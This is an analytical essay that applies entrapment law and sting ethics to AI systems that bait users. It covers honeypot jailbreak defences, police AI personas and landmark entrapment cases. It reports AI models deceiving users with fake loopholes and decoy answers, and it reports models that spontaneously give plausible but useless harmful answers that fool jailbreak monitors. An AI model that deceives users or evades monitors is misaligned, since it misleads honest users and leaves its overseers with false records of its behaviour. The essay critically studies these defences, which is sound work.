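# Entrapment law and sting ethics applied to AI systems that bait users

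## What baiting a user means and what entrapment law is for

Entrapment is improperly inducing someone to commit an offence in order to catch them. Courts developed entrapment law to deal with police officers and informers who pose as drug buyers, customers or friends, and philosophers have long argued over what, if anything, makes entrapment wrong. Some AI systems now do something similar by baiting users in conversation. Baiting means responding to a suspected wrongdoer in a way meant to draw out or encourage further steps toward wrongdoing. When a user appears to be planning harm, such a system plays along, without helping or refusing, so that the user reveals more or goes further.

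The company that builds or runs such a system, the provider, may have legitimate reasons for baiting users. A refusal often ends the conversation before anyone learns what the user intended. But a reply that encourages users to continue may also cause some of the wrongdoing it is meant to detect. Entrapment law grew out of the same worry about the police.

### One request, three replies

An angry user tells an AI assistant that his former partner has moved without telling him, and asks how to find her new address. He does not say why he wants it. He may have court papers to serve on her or may plan to wait outside her door, and the message alone doesn't show which.

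The assistant could refuse, perhaps adding that a lawyer can get papers to her without his knowing where she lives. It could ask neutrally why he needs the address. Or it could bait him by replying that there are ways to trace someone who has moved and asking what he is going to do when he finds her. It never gives him a method. The hint of help keeps him talking, and the question invites him to state a plan. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (Wu, Wang and Liao, 2025) describes bait replies of roughly this kind, which are relevant to the user's topic but useless in practice, and which serve to collect evidence of malicious intent.

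The replies differ in whether the assistant deceives the user, whether it encourages him, and whether it is after proof.

The refusal deceives nobody, and neither does the neutral question if the answer can change what the assistant does next. If the provider had already decided not to help whatever the user answered, the question would start to become a pretence. The bait depends on pretence because it implies help that the assistant will not give, but that alone does not make it entrapment. *The Concept of Entrapment* (Hill, McLeod and Tanyi, 2017), a philosophical attempt to define the term, treats deception as common in entrapment but probably not essential to it. For example, a plain-clothes detective who asks to buy drugs may say nothing false and simply not mention being a police officer.

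Encouragement matters more. Hill and colleagues contrast leaving a wallet on the pavement, which presents an opportunity, with telling a passer-by "You could steal that!" in the hope that he will. On their account, only the second can be entrapment. A chatbot will seldom be so blunt, so it matters whether hints count as encouragement. Tanyi, in *Entrapment, Temptation and Virtue Testing*, argues that heavy hints do, because someone who remarks that it would be good if a competitor "could be made to disappear" is recommending something. The bait in the example is close to encouragement. The phrase "when you find her" treats the search as settled and raises no objection to it, though it does not urge the user to go looking. Telling him that she owes him an explanation would be encouragement.

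Purpose is harder to see from outside. The neutral question may bring out the same ugly answer as the bait, and the provider may store both answers. But the neutral question is meant to help decide how to respond, while the bait is meant to build a record against the user. A transcript will not always show which purpose was at work, and the system's instructions and design documents are likely to be better evidence. The relevant purpose is presumably that of the people who designed or deployed the assistant, whether or not software can have intentions of its own. They do not need to have a particular user in mind. Tanyi gives the example of a billboard that urges passersby to do wrong, and a provider that sets its assistant to bait anyone who triggers a filter is in much the same position as whoever put up the billboard.

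### The vocabulary of undercover work

A sting is an operation that offers someone a staged chance to commit an offence in order to catch them. *Rethinking Entrapment* (Colquitt, 2004), by a law professor and former judge, gives the example of a pawnshop that police officers run to buy stolen goods from thieves. Many stings involve ordinary transactions. *R v Looseley* (2001), the House of Lords ruling that is the leading British decision on entrapment, recounts an English case in which plain-clothes officers bought single cans of lager from a shopkeeper whose licence did not allow him to sell single cans. The officers behaved as any customer might, and the judges saw nothing wrong in it.

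Inducement is pressure, persuasion, an unusual reward or other conduct that goes beyond offering an ordinary chance to commit a crime. The Ninth Circuit's *5.2 Entrapment*, a model instruction for juries in federal courts in the western United States, describes it as anything officials do that creates a serious risk that "an otherwise innocent person" will commit an offence. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *645. Entrapment*, an archived page of guidance for prosecutors, neither simply asking someone to commit a crime nor using deceit is inducement, but pleas based on need, sympathy or friendship can be.

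Predisposition is a person's readiness to commit the offence before the investigator approached. The U.S. Department of Justice warns against confusing it with intent, since a person may fully intend a crime and still have been entrapped into it. By the time the angry user types out a plan to confront his former partner, he may fully intend to carry it out. The only evidence of his predisposition in the chat is his first message, sent before the assistant hinted at help, which shows anger and a wish to find her.

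Virtue testing means tempting people who are not under suspicion to see who gives in. Tanyi uses the term more broadly, for any opportunity to do wrong that someone deliberately sets up to learn how a person will behave, and points out that the tester may hope the person passes. A colleague who leaves money on a desk to prove that Kim is not a thief is testing Kim's virtue but doesn't want the money stolen. An assistant that answered every request for a private address with bait, including requests from process servers and old school friends, would be virtue testing on a large scale.

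Writers use the word "entrapment" itself in more than one way. It can refer to an act, to a method of policing, or to a defence that an accused person raises at trial, as Hill, McLeod and Tanyi, in *Entrapment*, an encyclopedia entry, explain. There is also a dispute over whether the word already implies blame. Colquitt keeps it for police methods that are improper or arguably so, which is close to ordinary legal usage and to the definition given at the start. In their 2017 article Hill and colleagues prefer a neutral definition that leaves right and wrong for later. On their account someone entraps a target if that person

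- plans that the target commit an act;
- plans an act that is criminal, immoral, embarrassing or socially frowned upon;
- procures it by solicitation, persuasion or incitement;
- intends that evidence should link the act to the target;
- and intends that someone should thereby be able to prosecute or expose the target.

The breadth of the second condition matters for AI systems because bait most directly produces speech. If the user describes a violent fantasy and then goes to bed, he may have committed no offence, and so there would be no entrapment in the criminal sense. Yet an assistant set up to coax that description out of him, so that the provider can pass it to the police, appears to meet all five conditions. Hill and colleagues would call this civil moral entrapment, "civil" because no law-enforcement agent is behind it and "moral" because the act is shameful but not criminal. Their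 usual example is a journalist who lures a public figure into disgrace. If the hint of help instead leads the user to search for her, and the search or what follows is a crime, the criminal sense becomes relevant.

Legal definitions also vary. In Canadian law, an offer can count as entrapment even if nobody applies pressure. *Online Entrapment* (2023), a study of Canadian case law, quotes the rule from *R. v. Mack* (1988) that police must not offer people opportunities to commit crime unless they already reasonably suspect those people of criminal activity. The rule has an exception for certain genuine inquiries.

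### Monitoring and accidental encouragement

Baiting is different from watching. Police officers who hide behind trees with speed guns conceal the means of detection but do nothing to make anyone drive faster, and Hill and colleagues do not count this as entrapment. Similarly, a provider that scans conversations for threats may raise serious privacy questions, but the user writes what he would have written anyway.

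Lord Nicholls, one of the judges in *Looseley*, explained that police need to do more than observe because crimes such as drug dealing take place in private between willing parties, usually with no victim to report them. Detectives who only watched would miss most of these crimes. I think this argument applies only partly to chatbots, since the provider already has a complete record of the conversation. But the provider doesn't know the user's intentions, which bait is supposed to reveal.

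Baiting also differs from encouragement that a chatbot gives by accident. An assistant tuned to be agreeable might tell the angry user that his wish for closure makes sense and that he deserves answers. The effect on him could be as bad as that of any bait, or worse. But nobody designed the reply to draw him out, and Tanyi holds that causing someone to do wrong unintentionally is not procuring the wrong. Accidental encouragement is a safety failure, and the remedy is to fix the assistant. It becomes baiting if the provider notices that the assistant's warm tone gets suspects talking and keeps the tone for that reason.

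### What entrapment law is for

Colquitt traces two accounts of the law's purpose to *Sorrells v. United States* (1932). A Prohibition agent visited Sorrells at home, claimed to be a fellow veteran of the First World War, and asked him for whiskey as many as five times in about an hour before Sorrells fetched some. The Supreme Court majority and Justice Owen Roberts, who wrote for himself and two colleagues, agreed that the agent had gone too far but disagreed about why it mattered.

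One account is that entrapment law spares people who would not otherwise have offended. Its defenders have in mind someone like the defendant in *Sherman v. United States* (1958). A government informer met Sherman at a doctor's office where both were apparently being treated for drug addiction. The informer said his own treatment was failing, asked Sherman to find him narcotics, and kept asking until Sherman gave in. Sherman bought drugs and shared them with him at cost, apparently went back to using drugs himself, and was sentenced to ten years in prison. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Chief Justice Earl Warren reasoned that Congress could not have meant officials to enforce its laws by tempting innocent people, and that courts must distinguish a trap for the "unwary innocent" from one for the "unwary criminal". The counterpart in the running example is a user who would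 have calmed down by morning if the assistant had refused.

The other account is that the law keeps the state from manufacturing crime. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for four of the nine justices in *Sherman*, agreed with the result but called Warren's reasoning a fiction. An entrapped defendant has done everything the statute forbids, and temptation does not make the conduct less criminal, whoever does the tempting. Frankfurter argued that courts should refuse to convict because officials abuse their power when they use it "to promote rather than detect crime", and they abuse it just as much when the target has a criminal record. Lord Nicholls took a similar view in *Looseley*. He gave the example of an officer who badgers a vulnerable addict with ever larger sums until the addict supplies drugs, and called this "state-created crime". *Policing Entrapment* recounts that Canadian judges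 in the Nuttall case found that the police had exploited known vulnerabilities, applied persistent pressure and "manufactured the crime".

The two accounts lead to different legal tests, one centred on the defendant's predisposition and the other on the investigator's conduct, but they overlap. Warren, too, wrote that law enforcement's job does not include manufacturing crime. The Supreme Court of Canada combined both concerns in *R. v. Ahmad* (2020), a case about police calls to suspected drug lines. In a passage quoted by the BCCLA, a civil-liberties association that intervened, the judges warned that targeting people at random exposes them to temptation and causes crimes that would not otherwise have happened.

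The law may not achieve either purpose. Colquitt found 138 American appellate opinions from 2002 that dealt with an entrapment defence, and the defence succeeded in seven. He acknowledges that appeals are a poor sample because many cases end earlier in a plea, a dismissal or an acquittal. He also argues, independently of the count, that a defence that works only after arrest and prosecution comes late for the innocent and does little to discourage police who can disrupt a drug market without winning convictions.

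### How far the law reaches an assistant

Some of this law could apply directly to an AI system. If detectives ran the assistant, or had a provider bait suspects on their behalf, a court could treat the assistant's messages much as it treats an informer's. The informer in *Sherman* was unpaid, and the U.S. Supreme Court still held that the government could not disown him. But entrapment law is mostly an analogy for a provider that baits users for its own reasons. English courts have historically distinguished entrapment by private people and journalists from entrapment by the police, according to *Private informant entrapment as a form of Abuse of Process*, a paper from the London barristers' chambers 25 Bedford Row.

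The analogy with entrapment works better for protecting people from inducement than for objecting to state-created crime. A user who would otherwise have left his former partner alone is harmed as much when a company baits him as when a detective does. The objection to state-created crime is much weaker when the state played no part, although it returns if prosecutors build a case on what the company collected.

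An ordinary drug sting also differs in practice, because the suspect commits the offence with the undercover officer, who sees it happen and can arrest him on the spot. The angry user's offence, if he commits one, will probably happen outside the conversation, against a woman who does not know the conversation took place.

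## How AI systems bait users

Researchers and companies have built two broad kinds of baiting system. One works inside an assistant and baits users who ask for something dangerous. The other starts conversations with suspects on messaging apps and social media. Both resemble honeypots in computer security, where defenders set up a decoy, such as a fake server that looks easy to break into, to attract intruders and learn their methods.

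### The Active Honeypot Guardrail

Wu and colleagues published this design in October 2025 as a defence against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a language model to break its safety rules. Some jailbreaks unfold over several messages that each look fairly innocent, so a filter that checks one message at a time can miss them. An attacker can also learn from a refusal before trying again. Instead of refusing, the guardrail keeps the conversation going and collects what the user reveals.

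Suppose the angry user sends his request for his former partner's address to an assistant with this guardrail. The system first labels his message with a topic, from a list of thirteen that Wu and colleagues treat as prohibited or high-risk, and with a stage of a possible harmful plan: creation, execution, dissemination, reception, facilitation or regulation. His request might count as violent crime at the execution stage, or as something milder. The topics include malware and indiscriminate weapons, but also legal advice, political information and health consultation, which people often ask chatbots about. If he had mentioned court papers, the system might have labeled his message as legal advice, and he could still have received bait.

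Meanwhile the main model drafts a reply, and a response filter checks the draft for anything a person could act on, such as steps, quantities or sources. The filter rewrites only those parts, so that the reply stays on topic but has no practical use. In this case it might remove the name of a people-search website and keep a general remark about how people trace old contacts. Wu and colleagues want an attacker to think that "the question has been partially addressed".

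A separate bait model adds a question. The researchers made this model by further training Llama-3 8B, a small open model from Meta, on pairs of user messages and decoy questions. The question depends on the two labels. It stays close to what the user was talking about and gives him a sense of progress, but it must not contain procedures, tools or tips for avoiding detection. For the angry user, the question might be what he is going to do when he finds her.

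Another language model, acting as a judge, then checks his next message for signs of danger. The system also factors in how readily he follows the bait, how much detail he adds and whether his wording is evasive. If he writes that he will wait outside her door, the system counts this as evidence of malicious intent and can cut him off. If his answer is unclear, it can bait him again. Wu and colleagues write about diverting and intercepting such users but do not propose reporting them to anyone.

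Much of this could pass for ordinary helpfulness. Wu and colleagues expect honest users to experience the bait as a request for clarification, and "What do you need the address for?" would work well as one. But their design also lets the system simulate a way around the safety rules when necessary. A fake loophole suggests to users that they are close to getting something forbidden, which is much closer to encouragement than to clarification. A provider could keep the questions and drop the fake loopholes, and the published test doesn't show what it would lose by doing so.

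### What the test measured

Wu and colleagues tested the guardrail with an automated attacker and MHJ, a collection of jailbreak conversations. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, defended successfully in 19.96% of cases with only its built-in safeguards and in 98.05% with the full honeypot system. They call the experiment initial and promise larger ones.

The difference is large, but the bait may not account for much of it. The response filter removes usable details from the main model's replies, and that alone might defeat most of the attacks. The researchers compared GPT-4o by itself with the whole system, but did not test the filter without the bait. A provider would need that comparison before deciding that it has to deceive its users.

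The test also leaves out honest users. Wu and colleagues define the success of a defence as

(attacks blocked + harmless requests let through) / all requests.

The MHJ collection contains no harmless requests, as the paper acknowledges, so in this test the formula counts only blocked attacks. A guardrail that treated every message as an attack would score 100%. The result therefore doesn't show how often the system would bait someone with a harmless request, like the user with court papers, and that error rate largely determines who gets baited.

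### A score that can reward a dangerous reply

Wu and colleagues also propose a way to grade bait, the Honeypot Utility Score or HUS. It combines two numbers between 0 and 1, both of which come from language models acting as judges. A stands for attractiveness and depends on whether the user took the bait in the next message. F stands for feasibility and depends on whether someone could use the reply to do harm. An F of 0 means the reply is safe, 0.5 means it is specific but still unusable, and 1 means it is a complete or nearly complete recipe. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

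HUS = 2AF / (A + F)

In the paper's coding, A = 0 means the user clearly followed the bait, and A = 1 means the user ignored it, resisted it or became suspicious. Lower scores are better for both A and F. The system averaged 0.0818 for A and 0.0750 for F, and putting those averages into the formula gives about 0.078.

A harmonic mean is pulled strongly toward the smaller of its two numbers, so a dangerous reply can get a good score. If a reply contains fully usable harmful instructions (F = 1) and the user follows them eagerly (A = 0.01), its score is 2 × 0.01 × 1 / 1.01, or about 0.02. That is close to perfect and better than the system's own 0.078, even though the reply is as dangerous as the scale allows. If A is exactly 0, any harmful reply scores 0. The ideal reply, with both numbers at 0, gets no score because the formula divides zero by zero.

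A harmonic mean works well when higher numbers are better, because one low number then pulls the score down. Wu and colleagues could fix their score by taking the harmonic mean of 1 − A and 1 − F. The dangerous reply would then score 0, and the system's averages would give a score of about 0.92 out of 1.

That repair assumes that a low A means the bait worked, and the paper is inconsistent about this. Its coding of A fits that assumption, but Wu and colleagues also describe A as measuring how effectively the bait lures the user, which would make a high number good. They present 0.0818 as evidence of "sufficient attractiveness". Depending on which description is right, the simulated attackers took the bait either nearly every time or hardly ever, so the paper's only measurement of whether baiting draws people out is difficult to interpret.

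A also does not distinguish guilty users from innocent ones. It measures engagement with the bait, and a man who responds by explaining that he has papers to serve has engaged with it.

### HoneyTrap

The system that Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HoneyTrap*, introduced in January 2026 relies more heavily on pretence. It divides the work among four AI agents, each a language model with its own written role:

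- The Threat Interceptor delays its replies and keeps them vague, and does more of both as an attack develops.
- The Misdirection Controller has instructions to make attackers believe they are "on the verge of a successful jailbreak". It starts with partial answers and moves on to longer decoys in professional-sounding jargon.
- The Forensic Tracker records the conversation and writes an evidence report about the attacker's methods.
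- The System Harmonizer watches the other agents and adjusts how strongly the system responds.

Wu and colleagues use bait to find out what a user wants, while HoneyTrap mostly uses it to waste an attacker's time and computing power. Its instructions call for misdirection once a query looks harmful, so the system has largely classified the user's intent by then, and the evidence report is used to improve the defence. This is still baiting, because the Misdirection Controller encourages the user to go further toward something forbidden. If the system classified the angry user as an attacker, he might spend an evening on answers that always seemed about to give him an address.

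Li and colleagues tested HoneyTrap on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B, all of them well behind current models. They used 100 adversarial conversations of three to ten turns and compared HoneyTrap with four existing defences. On GPT-4, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time on average against HoneyTrap and 11.8% against the best of the other defences. On Llama 3.1, where HoneyTrap did worst, the figures were 14.0% and 22.2%. Li and colleagues report that HoneyTrap cut attack success rates by an average of 68.77% across the whole comparison. They also report that it misled attackers 118% more often and made them use 149% more resources.

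A common way of scoring defences is to search each reply for phrases such as "Sorry, I can't". A deceptive reply contains no such phrase, so this method would count it as a successful attack. Li and colleagues therefore had three language models grade each reply for harmfulness and for whether it was misleading, and combined the grades so that the quirks of one model would not dominate.

Unlike Wu and colleagues, they also included 100 harmless conversations, and they report that the system did not affect benign queries. But these conversations were easy to recognise as harmless. Eighty came from a standard benchmark of tasks such as writing, mathematics and coding, and the researchers chose the other twenty partly because they were clear and safe. The system may still mislead people whose innocent requests look suspicious, such as a process server who needs an address. Including such requests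 would have made this a better test of wrongful baiting.

### False answers that nobody designed

Some models deceive malicious users even though nobody built them to do so. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2026, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR) found that some of the most advanced models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but are subtly wrong or otherwise useless, even when they have other options. The study found no apparent cause for this tendency, which varied unpredictably between models of the same family. More capable models were better at producing convincing false answers.

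These answers fooled every monitor in the study that looks for jailbreaks by examining what the model writes. Linear probes, which are simple statistical tests of a model's internal activity, could still detect them. The study checked the probes on questions with verifiable answers.

Panfilov and colleagues compare the effect to a honeypot, because attackers may think they have succeeded when they have not. But like accidental encouragement, the effect becomes baiting only if a provider keeps it because it leads suspects to reveal themselves.

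A false answer can also do more damage than a refusal when the user is honest. If the assistant refuses to help the man with court papers, he knows he must look elsewhere, but if it gives him a plausible but useless method, he may waste days on it before a hearing. The false answer may also mislead the provider, whose monitors could record that the assistant helped with something dangerous when it gave no real help.

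In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) deliberately used answers like these. They had a model without safety restrictions write replies that look harmful to automated judges but that nobody could use. In one example, the reply to a question about building malware begins by telling the user to tap the Ctrl key three times. They then trained other models on pairs of replies to the same request, one useless and one truly harmful.

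The training discourages both the harmful reply and the useless one, but it discourages the harmful one more. It compares the average probability the model gives to the pieces of text in each reply, and pushes the useless reply's average above the harmful one's by a set margin. A refusal is still the preferred response to a dangerous request, but if an attacker gets past it, the model is more likely to produce nonsense than working instructions. In most settings, the method also made jailbreaks less likely to succeed at all.

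Simko and colleagues distinguish their method from earlier uses of honeypots as traps. Their method involves no questions about what the user plans to do next and requires no record against the user. It may therefore provide some of the protection that Wu and colleagues hope to get from bait, without trying to get users to reveal their intentions. However, a user who gets past the refusal would still receive a deceptive answer.

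### LURE and the sellers on Telegram

Other systems approach people who have never asked them for anything. In *The Imitation Game*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a bot called LURE to learn how sellers of illicit video sex chats operate on the messaging app Telegram. LURE poses as a customer and contacts people who appear to be selling the chats, which criminals use for scams and blackmail, among other things.

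LURE finds its targets by searching Telegram's directories for suggestive phrases and following links from one channel to the next. It collects up to 1,000 recent messages from each channel, and a language model classifies whether the channel advertises illicit services. The model sometimes refused to discuss sexual material, and the researchers treated a refusal as a hint that the channel was relevant. People then decided the borderline cases, which could include jokes and bait accounts.

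The bot opens the conversation, typically with "Hi, how much do your services cost?" The researchers kept this message vague so that sellers would have to explain what they offered. Once the seller replies, GPT-4 takes over and poses as a curious, casual customer who writes short messages and moves the conversation toward a sale. It can also handle prices and payment codes that sellers send as images. The conversation ends when the seller reveals a way to pay or stops replying, or when GPT-4 repeatedly refuses to continue.

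The team identified 120 suspected sellers across 98 groups and channels and counted 53 of them as engaged. Of those, 30 gave at least one payment method, eight broke off early and 15 never replied. The success rate is 57% if the silent accounts are included and 79% if they are not. Yao and colleagues take the 30 conversations as evidence that the sellers believed they were talking to a person. They may be right, but a seller who suspected a bot had little to lose by sending a payment code anyway. Most conversations were also short, with a median of three rounds.

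A person reviewed every message before the bot sent it. An ethics board approved the study, a law professor advised the team, and the researchers bought nothing and later deleted the data. They ended a conversation if the seller seemed unwilling or uncomfortable. They say their goal was to gather intelligence, "not to entrap or manipulate individuals", and the study's design mostly supports this. The sellers were already advertising, and the bot asked about prices as any customer might, like the plain-clothes officers who bought cans of lager in an earlier English case described in *Looseley*. However, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that paid video sex chat is a legal grey area in many countries, so some of the people they approached may not have been committing a crime.

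The safeguards would be hard to keep in the larger system the researchers have in mind. They hope eventually to flood criminal networks with bots, so that sellers and scammers waste time on customers who do not exist. But they limited the study to just over 50 conversations because a person had to check each message. A large deployment would need many more reviewers, or the bots would have to write unsupervised, including to people the language model had wrongly identified as criminals.

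### Overwatch and AI personas for police

American police departments have already bought bots of this kind. The New York company Massive Blue sells Overwatch, which uses AI-generated personas to talk to suspects by text message and on social media. 404 Media's investigation *This 'College Protester' Isn't Real. It's an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* (April 2025), based on dozens of public records requests, found that departments near the Mexican border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for it. Their targets included suspected drug and human traffickers, as well as "radicalized" activists and "college protesters".

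Liberty Nation, drawing on Wired's coverage, reports that a contract for Pinal County, Arizona, cost $360,000, which the state's Department of Public Safety paid from a grant for preventing human trafficking. The contract included round-the-clock social media monitoring and up to 50 AI personas in three categories of investigation.

The personas have detailed biographies. Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots* describes "Jason", a shy 14-year-old whose family comes from Ecuador, and a 25-year-old woman from Dearborn, Michigan, whose parents emigrated from Yemen. The company labels the woman "Honeypot". Other personas are pimps, escorts and protesters, and Liberty Nation also mentions an "external recruiter for protests".

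The protest recruiter is an odd persona for a crime-fighting product, because recruiting people for a protest is usually legal. If the persona urges someone to attend a march and records the reply, it may collect only political opinions. WBUR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (2026) discusses free speech in a radio item about a company that offers AI personas to police departments across the United States.

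According to Criminal Legal News, Overwatch begins by scanning public posts for potential suspects. The angry user might therefore attract a persona's attention by complaining about his former partner on a public forum, without asking anyone for her address. The persona could then befriend him and ask what he wanted to do about it. An assistant with a guardrail, by contrast, responds only after he makes a request.

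There is little evidence that Overwatch catches criminals. 404 Media knew of no arrests as of summer 2024. Criminal Legal News reports that Pinal County's sheriff had made none after six months and nearly half a million dollars, which is more than the contract price, although the office was pursuing a lead in an arson case. Massive Blue would not disclose how many arrests its product had produced or which departments used it, saying that disclosure could endanger investigations and victims. When a member of the county's board of supervisors asked how the program worked, the chief deputy said the details were essentially trade secrets. In *Massive Blue (Pinal County)*, the county also turned down the journalist Koebler's request for training materials and other records. Coverage since April 2025 has not provided the missing information, so outsiders still cannot tell how much the personas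 say without an officer's approval or how hard they push the people they talk to.

Undercover accounts are much older than AI. The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* (2025) reports that police in Memphis once ran a Facebook account for a fictional protester, "Bob Smith", to connect with local activists. AI makes such accounts more convincing and cheaper to run in large numbers. An officer who runs an account himself can tempt only as many people as his time allows.

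Fox 32 Chicago's *500 sex buyers arrested in national sting, including 45 in Cook County* reports that police in six American cities have also used fake internet ads that led would-be buyers of sex to AI bots. The bots talked with thousands of people, and the wider operation across 11 states led to 503 arrests. That total includes arrests from street stings and other decoy ads, so it does not show how many people the bots helped to catch, but it suggests that the bots talked to far more people than the police arrested.

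### AI-altered photographs

Police also use AI just to make a decoy's photographs, while an officer writes the messages. The Advocate, a Connecticut newspaper, describes several cases in *Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations* (2026). In Bloomfield, an officer used AI to make herself look younger while posing as a 14-year-old girl, and police arrested a 24-year-old man who allegedly kept sending her explicit messages after learning her supposed age. Detectives in Hartford put three altered pictures of a colleague in an online ad for sex. Three men answered, and police say the detective made her supposed age of 15 clear before they arranged to meet her at a hotel.

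The technique is several years old. The newspaper mentions a case in Contra Costa County, California, that the press reported in January 2022, and one in Texas that ended in a ten-year prison sentence. A Hartford lieutenant told the newspaper that he considered it unethical to use pictures of real children, and that the altered images let investigators appear credible without them.

A Michigan case from autumn 2026 shows how easily reports can make AI's role unclear. Police in Livonia arrested a Chicago-area man who had allegedly travelled to meet a 15-year-old boy. Cole's *Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child* (2026) calls the boy an "AI persona". But the man had been exchanging messages with an undercover officer, according to court records cited in CBS News' *Chicago-area man arrested after attempting to meet up with 15-year-old*. Bot Mutiny's *Livonia Police Used AI-Generated Teen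 Photo, Clearview AI and Flock in Sting* (2026), which relays 404 Media's account of the investigator's affidavit, adds that the dating profile had an AI-generated picture and no age, and that the man wrote first and the officer then told him "Caleb" was 15. The affidavit's allegations describe a fairly conventional sting that used an AI-generated photograph.

A convincing AI-generated photograph may persuade a suspect that the child is real. A chatbot that writes the messages can go further by reassuring him when he hesitates and asking him what he wants to do next, and it can do this with many people at once.

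The table below compares the systems and practices by their approach to the target.

| System or practice | Person approached | Who speaks first | What is offered | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Honeypot Guardrail | A user whose message touches a listed topic | The user | Hints of an answer or a loophole | A judge model and presumably the provider |
| HoneyTrap | A user whose query looks malicious | The user | The impression that a jailbreak is about to work | The system's own agents and presumably the provider |
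| Strategic dishonesty, which nobody designed | A user who makes a harmful request | The user | A false answer that looks usable | Nobody by design, though monitors may log it as real help |
| LURE | A suspected seller on Telegram | The bot | A possible sale | The research team |
| Overwatch | A suspected trafficker, an activist or a protester | Probably the persona | Contact with an apparent child, escort, pimp or fellow protester | The police and possibly Massive Blue |
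| AI-altered photographs | Someone who answers a profile or an ad | The suspect, in Livonia and Hartford | A meeting with an apparent child | The police, then prosecutors and courts |

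## How courts separate an offered chance from an induced crime

Courts generally let the police offer someone a chance to commit a crime but not induce them to commit it. They use two main tests. Under the subjective test, courts ask whether the defendant was predisposed, meaning ready to commit the offence before the investigator approached. Under the objective test, they ask whether the investigator's conduct was acceptable, whoever the defendant was. American federal courts use the subjective test, and some states use the objective one. English, Canadian and European judges also look mainly at what the police did.

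To compare the tests, suppose detectives run the assistant that the angry user consults, so entrapment law clearly applies. He later finds his former partner's address, waits outside her home on several evenings and is charged with stalking.

### The subjective test in Sorrells, Sherman and Russell

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Sorrells v. United States* (1932), the veteran who fetched whiskey for a Prohibition agent was charged with possessing and selling half a gallon of it. The majority reasoned, as Warren later did in *Sherman*, that Congress had not meant to punish "otherwise innocent" people whom officials lured into crime. This made the defendant's character decisive, because the law still covered anyone who was not otherwise innocent. It also made entrapment a matter for the jury, as part of deciding guilt. *United States v. Mayfield* (2014), a federal appeals ruling from the Seventh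 Circuit, retraces this history and calls the majority's theory of Congress's intent "loose".

Judge Learned Hand gave the test its present form when the *Sherman* case first reached an appeals court. He asked whether the agent had induced the offence and, if so, whether the accused was ready and willing to commit it without persuasion. Prosecutors argued that Sherman was ready because he had a nine-year-old conviction for selling drugs and a five-year-old one for possessing them. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and found no "ready complaisance" in his response to the informer. Sherman was apparently trying to give up drugs when the informer approached him, and the Seventh Circuit infers from this that an urge to do something is not the same as predisposition, since otherwise any recovering addict would be predisposed to obtain drugs. By the same reasoning, the angry user's wish to find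 his former partner does not show that he was ready to stalk her.

The test gives much less protection to someone who was already willing to commit the crime. In *United States v. Russell* (1973), an undercover agent supplied a scarce ingredient to men who were making methamphetamine. Russell had helped make the drug before and after the agent's visits, and he conceded that he might have been predisposed. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction. Under this rule, a user with a recent history of stalking might have no entrapment defence, no matter how hard the assistant pressed him.

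### Jacobson and the 26 months of mailings

In February 1984 Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, ordered two magazines from a California bookstore. They contained photographs of nude boys, though he testified that he had expected pictures of men 18 or older. Receiving the magazines was legal at the time, but within three months Congress made it a crime to receive sexually explicit pictures of children by mail, and postal inspectors found Jacobson's name on the bookstore's mailing list.

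In January 1985, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), a postal inspector wrote to Jacobson as the "American Hedonist Society" and sent a questionnaire about his sexual tastes. Later letters came from an invented research company and lobby for sexual freedom. Another inspector became his pen pal, "Carl Long", and professed to share whatever interests Jacobson had, a technique called mirroring. Jacobson wrote to Long twice and then stopped. None of these letters offered him anything illegal.

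By March 1987, after 26 months of mailings, the government still had no evidence that Jacobson had ever intentionally possessed child pornography. The Customs Service then sent him a brochure, and he placed an order that was never filled. The Postal Service wrote to him as the "Far Eastern Trading Company", dismissed public concern about such material as "hysterical nonsense" and claimed that lawyers had confirmed its parcels could not be inspected without a judge's permission. Jacobson asked for the catalogue and ordered a magazine, and the government arrested him after it was delivered. A search of his home found only the two magazines from 1984 and the government's mailings.

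The Court overturned Jacobson's conviction by five votes to four. The government did not dispute that it had induced the crime, so the Court had to decide whether he was predisposed to commit it. The majority accepted that he was ready to break the law by May 1987. But prosecutors had to prove that he had been ready before the government first approached him, because otherwise agents could create the readiness and then offer it as proof. The only evidence from before the mailings was a legal purchase. It suggested a taste that covered "a broad range, not all of which is criminal", and most people obey a law even when they dislike it. His replies to the surveys revealed fantasies and opinions but did not show that he would commit this crime.

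The majority contrasted this with an ordinary sting. If agents had simply offered him the illegal magazine and he had promptly ordered it, that would have been good evidence of predisposition.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, in dissent, noted that Jacobson had two chances to buy child pornography and took both. She would have measured his readiness from the moment the government suggested a crime. She considered the earlier letters political advocacy that he could have thrown away. She also worried that defendants would blame their crimes on anything an agent had said beforehand. A bribe-taker, for example, could claim that hearing about the money had created his greed. The majority replied that the government had accepted the earlier starting point when it argued the case.

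The starting point could matter a great deal with an assistant, because the angry user may have talked to it about the breakup for weeks while it kept agreeing that she had treated him badly. Under the majority's approach, prosecutors might have to prove that he was ready to stalk her before those conversations began. Under O'Connor's approach, they could judge his readiness from the first suggestion of a crime. *Mayfield* contains support for both, since one passage places predisposition before the defendant's first exposure to government agents, but the summary places it at the time the government "first proposed the crime".

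### What counts as inducement

Leslie Mayfield had served prison time for armed carjacking and was working a temporary job when a co-worker, who was a government informant, invited him to help rob a drug stash house. According to Mayfield, he refused for weeks while the informant talked to him at work about his low pay and his family's needs. The informant gave him $180 for car repairs and later gestured at his old gang tattoo, which Mayfield took as a warning about what happened to people who didn't repay debts. He agreed that day. The trial judge would not let him argue entrapment, and he received a 322-month sentence.

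The Seventh Circuit ordered a new trial because a jury should have decided whether to believe the defendant. It defined inducement as asking someone to commit a crime, plus other conduct that creates a risk that a person who would not commit it if left alone will do so. That conduct can include false statements, threats, pressure, rewards and appeals to sympathy. Contacting someone or suggesting the crime is not enough on its own.

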